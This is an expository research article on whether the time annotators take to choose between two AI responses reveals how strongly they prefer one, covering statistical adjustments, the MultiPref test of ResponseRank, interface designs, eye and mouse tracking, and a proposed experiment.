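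Task time is only loosely related to how people feel about a product. Kasper Hornbæk and Effie Law (2007), in *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures*, analysed raw data from 73 studies and found an average correlation of about 0.20 between efficiency and satisfaction, which corresponds to about 4% of the variance. The link seems closer when people give their opinion right after each task. In data from 90 usability tests, Sauro and Lewis (2009) found correlations of 0.44 to 0.60 among the usual measures when they used ratings of individual tasks, but only 0.16 to 0.24 when they used ratings of the whole test. Researchers who want to check latency against stated preference strength should therefore ask raters how strong their preference is after every pair, not once at the end of a session.

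### What carries over to annotation

Two practices from this work should help with AI responses: comparing each time with what is normal for similar text and a similar task, and combining time with other evidence. *SkillChain* (2026) describes tests of a shopping assistant that track both dwell time and how often people scroll to the end of an answer, because someone can reach the end without reading carefully. An annotation project could record dwell time and whether the annotator scrolled to the end for each response.

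The sample sizes used in search research are harder for annotation projects to copy. Liu and colleagues had at least 10,000 visits per page, while annotation projects usually have one to five judgments per pair. If latencies had a standard deviation of 180 seconds, roughly that of the time on clicked pages, the standard error of the mean would be 1.8 seconds with 10,000 judgments and 104 seconds with three. Pooling judgments from different pairs provides more data but reintroduces differences in length, difficulty and subject.

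Search companies can also check their interpretation of time against what people do next, such as rephrasing a query. The shopping assistant's developers can see whether people come back within a week. A paid annotator moves on to the next pair whether the last preference was strong or weak, so the log contains no comparable outcome. Showing the same pair again later could help, since weak preferences should reverse more often, but the annotator may remember the first choice.

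Even when later behaviour is available, it may measure something other than preference. Chen and colleagues found that slow answers discouraged further questions but did not detectably change votes. A researcher who used continued visits to validate latency could therefore end up measuring patience with a slow system instead of the strength of a preference between two texts.

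## Can statistical adjustment recover preference strength?

Search researchers found dwell time more useful once they compared each visit with what was normal for that kind of page. An analyst with a log of latencies can try a similar adjustment, because the log often records who judged each pair and how long the texts were. The standard corrections remove much of the time unrelated to preference strength, but they are much worse at isolating preference strength itself. In the most direct test on AI responses so far, adjusted latencies were no more useful than random numbers.

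### Adjusting for length

The simplest correction is to divide by the number of words:

time per word = latency / words in the pair.

Dividing latency by word count assumes that latency is proportional to length, which is false if any of the time is fixed. Suppose everyone spends 60 seconds on the form (an invented figure) and reads at 238 words per minute. A 400-word pair then takes 161 seconds, or 0.40 seconds per word, and the 1,160-word example pair takes 352 seconds, or 0.30 per word. If faster judgments are taken to mean stronger preferences, the short pair appears to have the stronger preference by latency but the weaker one by time per word. Both conclusions are wrong because nothing in the example depends on preference. Dividing also shrinks the signal more for longer pairs, since two seconds of hesitation adds 5 milliseconds per word to the short pair and less than 2 to the long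 one.

Psycholinguists have a similar problem when they compare reading times for sentences of different lengths. They often fit a line to the usual relationship between length and time, then study the residual, which is the gap between the actual time and the line. For latencies, which are skewed, the natural version uses logarithms:

log latency = α + β · log words + residual.

A residual of 0.1 means the annotator took about 10% longer than usual for a pair of that length. If β is 1, the adjustment is equivalent to using time per word, and a smaller β allows for time that doesn't grow with the text. The two pairs above imply a β of 0.74.

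The method assumes that the curve has the right shape. With a β of 0.74, the predicted time for a 2,320-word pair is 587 seconds, but the same assumptions about reading and the form give 645 seconds. Everyone who judged that pair would therefore seem to have hesitated 58 seconds longer than they did. A more flexible curve would fix this, but it would not account for differences between two pairs of equal length, such as one that contains code and one that contains plain prose, or between two people who read the same pair at different speeds.

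### Adjusting for the annotator

To deal with slow and fast people, an analyst can compare each latency with the same person's baseline:

adjusted latency = (log latency − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation.

Russell Fazio recommended baseline corrections to social psychologists in 1990, and survey researchers such as Jochen Mayerl have applied them to attitude questions.

The correction assumes that a person is faster or slower by the same factor on everything. The physicist and the biologist described earlier violate this assumption, because each is quick on one subject and slow on the other. The correction also assumes that preference strength doesn't affect the baseline. If the baseline comes from the same comparisons, the correction removes the real difference between a person with strong preferences on every pair and a person who barely cares about any of them, because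 both end up with an average adjusted latency of zero.

Taking the baseline from separate, neutral material avoids this. Attitude researchers can use filler questions, and an annotation project could time people on a passage that involves no choice. But the Dutch readers' speeds on two short texts correlated at only about 0.17, which suggests that a project would need many such passages per person.

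### Separating the pair from the person

Test designers have a model that estimates both effects at once. Wim van der Linden developed it for exams, where some questions take longer than others and some candidates work faster. *A Multidimensional Hierarchical Framework for Modeling Speed and Ability* (2018) gives the basic form:

log T = ξ − τ + ε,

where T is a person's time on an item, ξ is how much time the item demands, τ is the person's speed and ε is a normally distributed error. If the example pair demands 292 seconds, an annotator with a speed of 0.2 should take 239 seconds and one with a speed of −0.2 should take 357.

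The model estimates a pair's time demand from the latencies of everyone who judged it, so unlike a word count, the estimate accounts for code, tables, difficult sentences and anything else that slows people down. It needs several judgments per pair, because a single slow judgment could mean either that the pair was demanding or that the annotator was slow that day.

The bigger problem is that preference strength is partly a property of the pair. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model*, which concerns careless answers to surveys, adds a term that makes the difficulty visible. Simplified, its formula for attentive respondents is

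log T = ξ − τ − γ · distance + ε,

where the distance is how far a respondent's own attitude lies from the middle of the question's answer scale. If γ is positive, people with clear attitudes answer faster. For two AI responses, preference strength would take the place of distance.

Suppose a pair of responses would take 300 seconds to compare if annotators had no preference, but everyone prefers the same response strongly enough to cut the time by 10%, to 270 seconds. Another pair takes 270 seconds and leaves everyone indifferent. The latencies are identical, so the model assigns both pairs the same time demand. It can still detect that one annotator has a stronger preference than the others on a particular pair, but it can't recover the average strength for that pair from latency, and a reward model needs that average. The survey model avoids this problem by estimating each person's attitude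 from their answers to many questions. In annotation, that would mean estimating preference strength from the choices first, so latency would no longer be an independent measure of it.

The basic model also makes three independence assumptions, which *Conditional Dependence across Slow and Fast Item Responses* sets out. A person's answers should be unrelated to each other once the analyst knows the person's ability, and the person's response times should be unrelated to each other once the analyst knows the person's speed. Once both ability and speed are known, the answers should be unrelated to the times. Studies of test data often find that the last assumption fails, and *A Psychometric Perspective on the Associations between Response Accuracy and Response Time* describes research on the patterns left in the residuals.

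Recovering preference strength from latency depends on a failure of this kind, because the signal would have to be in the residual. But phone calls, searches for sources and expertise in the subject also affect the residual. *Unveiling local dependencies in accuracy and speed* describes one such effect, in which an item takes relatively more or less time for one person than for the average person. The estimate of speed also depends on how much a person prioritizes accuracy. According to *An Overview of Models for Response Times and Processes in Cognitive Tests*, van der Linden noted that the same person would appear slower and more able after deciding to put accuracy first. The overview calls the model useful for measurement but stresses that it doesn't describe how people arrive at an answer.

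### Adding reading time to the drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model does describe how people arrive at a choice, so a natural idea is to give each pair its own non-decision time, n:

mean latency = n + (a/v) · tanh(av).

A change in the non-decision time n, which includes reading, can offset a change in the drift v (preference strength) and leave the mean latency the same. Suppose that the boundary a (caution) is 1.5, the mean latency is 293.0 seconds and nearly all annotators chose the same response. A drift of 2 fits these data if n is 292.25 seconds, and a drift of 3 fits them equally well if n is 292.50 seconds. To choose between the two, the analyst would have to know the reading time to within a quarter of a second.

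The variance of the latencies might help separate decision time from reading time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* suggests that future work could estimate non-decision times from data with a method by Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues, which uses both the mean and the variance of the times. A constant delay raises the mean but doesn't change the variance, so the variance should reflect only the decision. With long texts, however, the delay varies because people read at different speeds. If reading times for one pair have a standard deviation of 40 seconds, the latencies have a standard deviation of 40.04 seconds for a weak preference (a drift of 0.2) and 40.01 seconds for a clear one (a drift of 1). Detecting that difference would take millions of judgments of the same pair.

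Echenique and colleagues use a different method for a delay that is the same for everyone. They average e^(−λt) over all latencies t, for three values of λ. The larger λ is, the more the average depends on the fastest latencies. The delay contributes a term proportional to λ to the logarithm of that average, and the boundary contributes one proportional to √λ, so a weighted combination of the three logarithms can isolate the delay or the boundary. They prove that both estimates converge to the true values if the delay is constant, but leave random or varying delays to future work.

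Reading times vary a great deal, but the fastest latencies dominate the estimate of the delay, so in a large sample it would end up near the shortest reading time. The method then subtracts this delay from every latency and weights each choice according to the time left. With a boundary of 1.5, a choice with half a second left gets a weight of about 2.3, while one with ten seconds left gets less than a millionth. Annotators who read for ten seconds longer than the fastest reader would have almost no influence on the result.

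### Comparing like with like

With stratification, the analyst compares latencies only within groups that should have similar non-decision times, such as pairs of similar length judged by the same annotator. This removes the need for a formula for reading time. Kaufmann and colleagues built their method, ResponseRank, on this idea. They assume only that within a group, faster choices tend to go with stronger preferences.

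ResponseRank sorts the comparisons in a group from fastest to slowest. The reward model then gives each comparison a strength s, which is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. An artificial item with a strength of zero goes at the bottom of the list. For two comparisons, the probability that the model assigns to the observed order is

P = e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + 1) × e^(s₂) / (e^(s₂) + 1),

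where s₁ belongs to the faster choice. If s₁ is 1.7 and s₂ is 0.5, the probability is 0.42. If the two are the other way round, it falls to 0.17. Training raises the probability of the observed orders, so it pushes the model towards a wider score gap for the faster choice. The item at zero also pushes both strengths above zero, which teaches the model which response people chose. When a group contains only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

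Using only the order of the response times limits the damage from interruptions. If an annotator goes to lunch in the middle of a comparison, that comparison falls to the bottom of its group, no matter how long the lunch lasts.

If a length group runs from 900 to 1,300 words, its longest pair takes 101 seconds more to read than its shortest. Narrower groups reduce that difference but leave more comparisons alone in their group, with nothing to be compared with. In the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used, about 2% of comparisons were alone when grouped by annotator only, 14% with eight length groups per annotator, and 42% with 32. Further grouping by subject, session or time of day would leave even more comparisons alone, and it still wouldn't distinguish two minutes spent checking a citation from two minutes spent on email.

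### Which time should an analyst remove?

All these methods require deciding what to adjust for, which depends on what causes what. Length is a confound because it affects both latency and preference. Preference strength also affects latency. People with strong preferences spend less time weighing the responses and may stop reading sooner, but they may also spend more time re-reading, since de Langis and colleagues found that people return more often to the response they choose.

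Unlike response length, the amount of text the annotator actually reads is partly a result of the preference. The preference can't have changed anything that was already settled before the annotator saw the pair, as length was.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that the length of pairs has a standard deviation of 300 words, and that longer pairs tend to produce stronger preferences, with a correlation of 0.2. An annotator whose preference is one standard deviation stronger reads 40 fewer words, which saves 10 seconds, and spends one second less on weighing. The true effect of the stronger preference is then to shorten the latency by 11 seconds. What the analyst finds depends on the adjustment:

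| Adjustment | Apparent effect of a stronger preference |
|---|---|
| None | 4 seconds slower |
| For the length of the pair | 11 seconds faster |
| For the words actually read | 1 second faster |

Without adjustment, the estimated effect of preference strength on judgment time has the wrong sign, because strong preferences come with longer texts. Adjusting for text length gives the correct estimate. Adjusting for the number of words read removes ten-elevenths of the effect, because most of it comes from people reading less when their preference is strong.

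If longer pairs produce weaker preferences instead, with a correlation of −0.2, the unadjusted effect is 26 seconds, and latency looks more than twice as informative as it is. This may be the more realistic case for some material. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested whether six features of a text, including rare words, negation and hedging, predict disagreement between the people coding it. Only length had a statistically significant association, with more disagreement on longer texts. However, the coders were not comparing AI responses, and disagreement is only a rough sign of weak preferences.

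Adjusting for the number of words read can also create a false pattern. An annotator may read little because of a strong preference or because of impatience. Among people who read only 260 of the example pair's 1,160 words, those without a strong preference must mostly be impatient, and impatient people also tend to spend less time weighing the options. Within this group, weak preferences could therefore come with fast decisions, even though they generally come with slow ones.

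If part of the difference in preference strength between two pairs comes from their length, even a latency correctly adjusted for length can't show that part. The analyst has to get it from the choices or the texts.

### How much noise is too much?

Suppose that an analyst has removed every confound. What remains of the latency is a decision component that perfectly reflects preference strength, with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, and unrelated variation with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. The highest possible correlation between latency and strength, ignoring its sign, is

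3 / √(3² + 60²) ≈ 0.05.

These figures are invented to illustrate a limit and do not explain any particular dataset's results. Nobody has measured how much decision time varies between pairs of long AI responses.

With about 3,100 comparisons, a standard significance test would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.05, and many datasets are larger than that. But a researcher can be confident that a link exists and still be unable to use it on individual comparisons. The table shows how often the faster of two choices would reflect the stronger preference, assuming both quantities are normally distributed.

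| Unrelated variation (standard deviation) | Highest possible correlation | Faster choice is the stronger preference |
|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 0.05 | 51.6% |
| 30 s | 0.10 | 53.2% |
| 10 s | 0.29 | 59.3% |
| 5 s | 0.51 | 67.2% |
| 3 s | 0.71 | 75.0% |

To reach 67%, the analyst has to reduce the standard deviation of latency by eleven-twelfths, from 60 seconds to 5. Typical adjustments achieve far less. If length correlates with latency at 0.47, adjusting for it reduces the standard deviation from 60 seconds to 53 and raises the limit from 0.050 to 0.057.

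### The test on MultiPref

Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on MultiPref, which has 10,461 pairs of AI responses to 5,323 prompts. Four of the 227 annotators judged each pair, two with a graduate degree in a relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers. Each annotator either chose the better response and said whether it was clearly or slightly better, or called a tie.

The researchers dropped pairs in which either text exceeded 1,024 tokens and set aside 2,000 pairs for testing. For each remaining pair, they randomly picked one of the four judgments, since most training sets have only one judgment per pair. They also dropped ties, which made up 26% of the judgments. For the latency version, they grouped comparisons by annotator and by eight levels of length, then formed rankings of at most two comparisons within each group. Each annotator had about 25 usable comparisons on average,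 or three per group.

They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta, and repeated the experiment 30 times with different random splits. The main measure was the score on RewardBench 2, a reward-model benchmark that doesn't use MultiPref's prompts.

| What determined the order of the comparisons | RewardBench 2 score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Latency, within annotator and length groups | 47.2 | ±2.0 |
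| Random numbers | 47.7 | ±1.7 |
| Nothing (choices only) | 52.6 | ±1.0 |
| Stated strength | 53.2 | ±1.2 |
| Agreement between annotators | 55.6 | ±0.9 |

Ranking by latency did no better than ranking by random numbers, and both did about five points worse than using no ranking. A false ranking does harm because it makes the reward model learn differences in preference strength that don't exist.

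On the held-out MultiPref pairs, the model trained with latency was about as accurate (72.4%) as one trained with random numbers instead (72.2%). Both beat the model trained on choices alone (70.9%), so without the random version, a researcher could easily have credited the improvement to latency. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that any ranking, even a meaningless one, keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. Stopping the choices-only model after two passes through the data instead of three raised its accuracy to 74.2%, higher than either of the others.

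The result changed very little when the researchers grouped by annotator alone, used between 2 and 32 length groups, or used no groups, so the choice of groups doesn't explain it.

The correlations in the data may explain why. Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement between annotators as a stand-in for preference strength, so a useful latency measure should have a clearly negative correlation with agreement.

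| Quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Latency and length, within annotators | +0.47 |
| Length and agreement, within annotators | −0.07 |
| Latency and agreement, overall | −0.05 |
| Latency and agreement, within annotators | −0.08 |
| Latency and agreement, within annotators and length groups | −0.05 |

Comparing annotators only with themselves helped slightly. Adding length groups undid the improvement, and the standard formula for removing a third variable gives almost exactly the same figure:

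(−0.08 − 0.47 × (−0.07)) / √((1 − 0.47²)(1 − 0.07²)) ≈ −0.05.

Length accounted for about two-fifths of the weak link between time and agreement within annotators, because longer texts took more time and produced slightly less agreement. An analyst could have learned that part from word counts without timing anyone.

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that grouping by annotator alone is preferable in this dataset. That makes sense if the goal is to predict agreement by any available means. For testing whether latency measures preference strength, −0.05 is the fairer figure, because −0.08 includes the effect of length. Either way, the link is too weak to order individual comparisons. By the same calculation as in the noise table, latency would put two comparisons in the right order 51.6% of the time at a correlation of −0.05, and 52.5% at −0.08.

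### Stated strength and agreement

Stated strength beat latency by six points on RewardBench 2, but it beat choices alone by only 0.6, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). One reason is that it had just two levels, "slight" and "clear", so ResponseRank could rank two comparisons only if their labels differed. A third of the comparisons had no other comparison to be ranked against. Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that people's reports of their own preference strength are noisy.

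Those reports do contain some information. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared responses from AI assistants on a five-point scale, from one being "much better" to the other being "much better". Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when they had originally called it only "slightly better". The researchers therefore used only the "much better" judgments to test their models. The sample is small, but latency should be checked against repeated judgments in the same way.

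Agreement was the only signal that clearly helped. To score it, Kaufmann and colleagues counted a clear preference as 1 and a slight one as 0.5, then divided the difference between the two responses' totals by four. Three clear votes for one response and one slight vote for the other give (3 − 0.5)/4 = 0.625. The score measures only consensus, so it stays high even if the sampled annotator was the one who disagreed with the other three. With this signal, the reward model matched the choices-only model's final score using about 30% fewer pairs.

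Agreement's advantage over latency may come partly from having more data about each pair, since agreement draws on four people's judgments while latency and stated strength come from one. A project that collects one judgment per pair would have to pay for three more to get the same signal, whereas latency costs almost nothing to record.

Opposite tastes are a problem for this signal too, because two clear votes for each response give a score of zero, the same as four ties. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) excluded pairs with only ties or slight preferences and still found enough disagreements in MultiPref and another dataset to develop a taxonomy of their causes. Unlike agreement, an annotator's latency could in principle distinguish a strong minority preference from indifference.

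Published data may not preserve the original disagreement either. For *HelpSteer3*, Wang and colleagues kept the three judgments of each pair that agreed most and excluded pairs where even those three differed by more than two points. This filtering makes sense for producing clean labels, but it removes many of the low-agreement cases an analyst would need to estimate preference strength.

### Why did latency fail?

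Kaufmann and colleagues think that MultiPref's long annotation form may have hidden the signal, because the recorded time includes the extra ratings and written reasons. They recommend testing latency on datasets with simpler forms and note that length explains only part of the variation in latency.

The form probably added a lot of variation, but removing it might not be enough, because the variation from reading would remain. In the noise illustration, suppose the form accounts for half of the variance in the unrelated time. Removing it would lower the standard deviation from 60 seconds to 42 and raise the highest possible correlation from 0.05 to 0.07. MultiPref can't show how much each part contributed, because its log has a single time for everything.

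ResponseRank itself can work when the times contain a clear signal. Kaufmann and colleagues also tested it on simulated choices, with 50 training comparisons in each of 100 runs. They divided the comparisons into five groups, as if from five annotators, and multiplied all the times in a group by the same random factor. In one version, time depended exactly on preference strength. In another, both choices and times were noisy. In a third, a drift-diffusion model generated both. The table shows how often the trained models predicted new choices correctly.

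| Simulated data | Choices only | Times ranked within groups | Times ranked without groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 77.7% | 82.1% | 73.3% |
| Noisy | 76.9% | 80.8% | 71.0% |
| Drift-diffusion | 76.3% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Grouping turned a harmful signal into a useful one in all three versions. Converting each judgment time directly into a preference strength with a fixed formula reached 83.2% on the exact data when all groups worked at the same speed but only 64.2% when their speeds differed, which is a good reason to use ranks within groups.

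However, the simulations were a much easier test than real annotation. The only confound was each group's speed, and the method was given the group for every comparison. In the drift-diffusion version, non-decision time was always 0.3 seconds before the group's speed factor was applied, and even so the improvement over choices alone was only 1.4 points. The simulations didn't include reading, so they don't show whether grouping would work when reading times differ by minutes.

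The MultiPref result is therefore strong evidence against using the total time from a long form to measure preference strength, even after adjusting for annotator and length. It is weaker evidence about latency on a form with a single question, and it provides little evidence about very long texts, since the researchers removed them. A more informative test would time the choice separately from the rest of the form and have people judge some pairs twice, so that latencies could be checked against reversals as well as agreement.

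## Can an interface separate reading from deciding?

An interface could separate some factors that statistics can't separate afterwards. Designers can show the two AI responses one after the other, block the choice until the annotator has had time to read both, start the clock at the end of reading, or have people choose between short summaries. Each design changes the task as well as the timing. The main obstacle is that people form opinions while they read, so little of the decision may remain by the time they finish reading.

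### Four ways to time a narrower interval

The simplest design puts each AI response on its own screen and uses a third screen for the choice. At 238 words per minute, an annotator spends 116 seconds reading the prompt and the 400-word response of the example pair, then 176 seconds reading the 700-word response. If the choice takes another three seconds, the log records that time separately.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues used a staged design in their eye-tracking study, in which 24 participants read and rated one AI response, then read and rated another, and only then chose between them. Anyone who had rated one response higher had little left to decide. A staged design without ratings would leave more of the decision for the last screen, but annotators would still start comparing the responses while reading the second one.

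Separate screens also make it harder to check one text against the other. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, people re-read something in about half of the trials. If they couldn't return to an earlier screen, they would have to rely on memory. A back button would let them re-read, but it would mix reading and deciding again.

A second option is to keep the choice buttons locked until the annotator has had time to read both texts. This prevents five-second choices but doesn't isolate decision time. Suppose the buttons for the example pair unlock after 292 seconds, and every annotator decides two seconds after they stop reading.

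| Annotator | Has decided after | Waits for the buttons | Time from unlocking to choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops reading early because one response is clearly worse | 143 s | 149 s | 0 s |
| Reads everything at 300 words per minute | 234 s | 58 s | 0 s |
| Reads everything at 238 words per minute | 294 s | 0 s | 2 s |
| Reads everything at 175 words per minute | 400 s | 0 s | 108 s |

The last column mostly reflects reading speed. Locking the buttons also hides when someone would have stopped reading early, which may have been the best sign of a strong preference. A wait of two and a half minutes also gives people a reason to switch to another task. Unlocking the buttons when someone scrolls to the end of both texts avoids the wait, but anyone can scroll to the end in a few seconds without reading.

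A third design lets annotators press a button when they finish reading, and measures the time from then until they choose. This excludes the first reading and any streaming delay from the measured time, however fast the person reads. It works only if people press the button before they decide, but many will probably press it when they are ready to choose. If the texts stay on screen, the measured time also includes any re-reading.

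The fourth approach is to shorten the texts. Two 30-word summaries take 15 seconds to read at 238 words per minute, and readers at 175 and 300 words per minute differ by about 9 seconds instead of 166. A list of extracted differences, such as "only the first answer gives a source", could be even shorter. But whoever writes the summary or the list determines what the annotator can react to. If the summary leaves out an invented citation, the citation can't affect the choice. The time would at best measure how strongly people prefer one summary to the other, and two texts with similar summaries can differ greatly in quality.

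### Opinions form during reading

Hastie and Park (1986), in *The Relationship Between Memory and Judgment*, distinguished on-line judgments, which people form as they take in information, from memory-based judgments, which they form later from what they can recall. People's opinions correlate with what they remember when judgments are memory-based, but Hastie and Park found that the correlation is usually about zero when judgments are on-line.

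*An Impression-Driven Model of Candidate Evaluation* (Lodge, McGraw and Stroh, 1989) describes an on-line judgment as a running tally. The person updates the tally with each new piece of information and can then forget the information. The tally is much like the accumulating evidence in the drift-diffusion model, except that it accumulates during the reading that a staged interface tries to exclude.

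Whether people judge on-line or from memory depends mainly on their goal when they first see the information. According to Lodge and colleagues, people judge on-line if they are trying to form an impression, and from memory if they were trying to memorise the material, or had no particular purpose and only later learned that they had to give an opinion. Annotators know from the start that they will have to choose, so most of their judgments should be on-line.

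Suppose, in a drift-diffusion model, that an annotator with a boundary (level of caution) of 1.5 starts weighing the two texts five seconds before pressing the "finished" button. By then, 92.5% of weak preferences (a drift of 0.2) and 99.2% of clear ones (a drift of 1) have already reached a boundary. Averaged over all choices, the remaining decision time is 0.13 seconds for weak preferences and 0.01 for clear ones. The difference in measured decision time between weak and clear preferences therefore shrinks from 0.8 seconds to 0.12.

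In this example, a long pause after reading would still suggest a weak preference. A quick choice would reveal almost nothing about the preference's strength, since nearly all choices would be quick. Timing might therefore identify some weak preferences, but it couldn't show which of the others were strongest.

The time after reading also depends on when the reader formed an opinion. In *Perceiving Individuals and Groups* (Susskind, Maurer and colleagues, 1999), students read 16 short statements about people's behaviour, such as winning a chess tournament, each shown on a computer for six seconds. Some students thought all the statements described one person, while others thought each described a different member of a group of friends, or a different student picked at random. After a three-minute filler task, the students rated traits such as intelligence.

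| Statements described | Mean time per trait rating | Mean time for the first trait rating | Mean rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 4.74 s | 5.04 s | 5.98 |
| A group of friends | 6.16 s | 7.43 s | 5.29 |
| Students picked at random | 6.16 s | 8.21 s | 4.92 |

Susskind and colleagues had predicted this pattern because people tend to form an impression of an individual as they read, but are more likely to judge a group from memory. Hertel and Bless (2000), in *"On-line" versus memory-based judgments*, also found that judgment times reliably distinguish these two kinds of judgment. The 1.4-second difference between judging one person and judging a group is larger than the 0.8-second difference between a weak and a clear preference in the drift-diffusion example. If some annotators judge as they read and others judge from memory, an analyst could easily mistake the resulting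 difference in times for a difference in preference strength.

The students' ratings of one person were also more extreme, though, so stronger opinions may explain some of the extra speed, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

A designer could try to prevent on-line judgments by hiding the purpose of the task. Lodge and colleagues had 422 participants read a brochure listing a congressman's 40 policy positions, and hid the purpose from 100 of them by having them rate how easy each statement was to understand. The others rated how much they liked each position and tried to form an overall impression. In annotation, this would work for one pair at most, because the annotator would then expect to choose. The choice would also depend on what the annotator happened to remember from 1,100 words.

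Some psychologists doubt that judgments depend so little on memory. Moser (1992), in *Does Memory Affect Judgment?*, argues that asking people to recall the original information misses some of what they have in mind when they judge. A measure based on people's self-generated thoughts showed a link between memory and judgment, but a recall test did not. *Memory strategies mediate the relationships between memory and judgment* likewise argues that finding the link requires more comprehensive memory tests than Hastie and Park used. Annotators may therefore still weigh the two responses after they finish reading, especially if the responses are close.

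Hiding the texts before the choice might at least weaken the effect of length. In *The effect of the amount of information and its relevance* (1986), the amount of information affected judgment time more when people could see it than when they judged from memory. But that study compared judgments based on one trait with judgments based on three, which is far less information than people must compare in responses hundreds of words long.

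### Following the eyes or the mouse

Eye tracking measures reading directly, without dividing the task into stages. A camera records where the eyes pause, and software matches each pause to a word. Adding up the lengths of the pauses gives the time spent on each text. Small errors can place a pause on the wrong line, and Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had to correct for this. Webcams are cheaper but less precise. De Langis and colleagues considered them unsuitable for tracking the small eye movements of reading, while Chang and colleagues used them with large text and wide line spacing.

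Mouse tracking needs no camera. Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Mouse Tracking for Reading (MoTR)*, tested the blurred-text method that de Langis and colleagues later used with annotators. People sometimes stopped the mouse on individual words, much as the eyes do, and sometimes moved it steadily across the text, slowing down at difficult places. The times for each word correlated well with eye-tracking data for the same texts. They matched those data better than times from self-paced reading, in which people press a key to reveal each new piece of text.

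An analyst can also separate the time spent on a first reading from the time spent rereading. *Modeling Bottom-up Information Quality during Language Processing* (2025) used the time a person spent revealing each word on the first pass. For the example pair, such a record would show how long an annotator spent first reading the 700-word response and how long they spent going back to it, so the analyst wouldn't have to assume a reading speed of 238 words per minute. But it wouldn't show how much of either time went into weighing the responses, because people can compare the two while looking at a word.

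Blurring the text may also slow people down. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, annotators who agreed with each other took 315 milliseconds per word, compared with 252 milliseconds for someone reading at 238 words per minute. Over the 1,100 words of AI responses in the example pair, the difference is 69 seconds. The two figures come from different people and tasks, so some of the difference may come from having to compare texts rather than from using the mouse.

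Recording the mouse on an ordinary screen may be enough to measure reading time for long responses, where the reading problem is worst. Chang and colleagues found that scrolling through long texts makes the mouse follow the eyes. Their participants also read the left response faster, so even a perfect record of reading time would need an adjustment for position.

### Which response, or by how much?

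Mouse and gaze records helped Chang and colleagues predict which response people preferred, raising accuracy from about 55% to 64%. The improvement may be slightly smaller than reported, because they chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested on. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%.

A signal can predict which response an annotator will choose without measuring how strongly they prefer it. If every annotator looked last at the preferred response before clicking, the last look would predict every choice perfectly but contain no information about the strength of the preference.

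Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, tracked the eyes of 30 people as they made 1,800 choices, each between two AI-generated images. After each choice, people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. About a second before they pressed the key, their gaze moved towards the image they would choose, and the last place they looked predicted the choice 76% of the time. This final shift was similar at every level of confidence, with no statistically significant differences.

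How often people switched between the images was a better clue to their confidence. They switched 0.38 times per second when confidence was low and 0.31 times when it was high, a difference of less than one switch over an average choice of 11 seconds. The researchers also tested how well different measures separated high-confidence choices from the rest.

| Information used | Accuracy | Chance of ranking a confident choice above an uncertain one |
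|---|---|---|
| Number of switches between the images | 66% | 70% |
| All gaze features | 62% | 67% |
| Latency | 58% | 66% |
| Always guessing "uncertain" | 55% | 50% |

Latency ranked choices by confidence almost as well as the switches did, even though it looks nearly useless in the accuracy column. This is encouraging for using latency when people can take in the options quickly, but it probably wouldn't do as well with two long texts, where reading adds minutes. Confidence also differs from preference strength, because someone can be certain that one image is only slightly better.

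Lopez-Cardona and colleagues' data are less encouraging for text. The researchers picked the two most contrasting AI responses to each prompt, so the differences in quality should have been unusually large. Even so, people's time per word differed by only about a fifth of a standard deviation between responses labeled preferred and rejected, though these readers hadn't assigned the labels themselves.

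Chang and colleagues have data that could test preference strength more directly. Their participants rated the quality of each response on a five-point scale, and the difference between two ratings would roughly measure it. The researchers haven't analysed these ratings yet.

### Annotators who know someone is watching

Eye and mouse records can reveal more about a person than a single timestamp can. Chang and colleagues obtained consent, kept no video and removed workers' identities before publishing the data. They warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without permission.

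Asking annotators for consent to record their eyes may make them read more carefully than usual, because they know they are being recorded. An annotator who would normally give up on a bad response after 100 words might finish it to look conscientious. The reading time would then be accurate, but the recording would lose the early stop that signalled a strong preference. Recording people secretly would avoid this problem but deny them the chance to refuse.

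Researchers could estimate the effect of awareness of monitoring by telling everyone that the site might record mouse movements, then showing a reminder on a random half of the pairs. If people read more when they see the reminder, data from closely monitored studies won't fully apply to ordinary annotation.

### A decisive experiment

To test whether any timing measure reflects preference strength, researchers need an estimate of strength that doesn't come from time. Birnbaum and Jou (1990) originally planned a similar check, comparing a scale derived from the times people took to compare things with scales from people's judgments, but realised that theories of response time were incomplete.

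Researchers could take accurate 500-word AI responses and make worse versions by replacing one, two or four sentences with false ones of the same length. Pairing each original with one of its worse versions would vary the quality gap while keeping the amount of reading the same. A second set of pairs would keep the number of errors the same and vary the length of the responses from 250 to 1,000 words. In both sets, the original would need to be placed on the left or right at random.

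Repeated choices would provide the independent estimate of strength. If people pick the better answer with probability p, the Bradley–Terry model gives a score gap of

ln(p / (1 − p)).

A quality gap that produces 75% correct choices scores 1.10, and one that produces 90% scores 2.20. With 100 choices each, the standard errors would be about 0.23 and 0.33. The errors in the responses should be subtle enough to avoid unanimous choices, because the formula gives no finite score when 100% of choices are correct.

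Annotators might remember a pair they had already judged, so each person should judge many different pairs with the same number and kind of errors. The score should come from one group of people and the times from another. Otherwise, careless annotators who are both fast and inconsistent could make it look as if people decide quickly when their preferences are weak.

The researchers would randomly assign the timed group to an ordinary side-by-side screen, separate screens, or a screen with a "finished reading" button. They could then compare several measures:

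- the whole latency, with and without adjustment for length and annotator
- the time from the end of reading to the choice
- the number of switches between the two texts
- the extra time spent on the chosen text
- stated strength, as a rival that needs no clock

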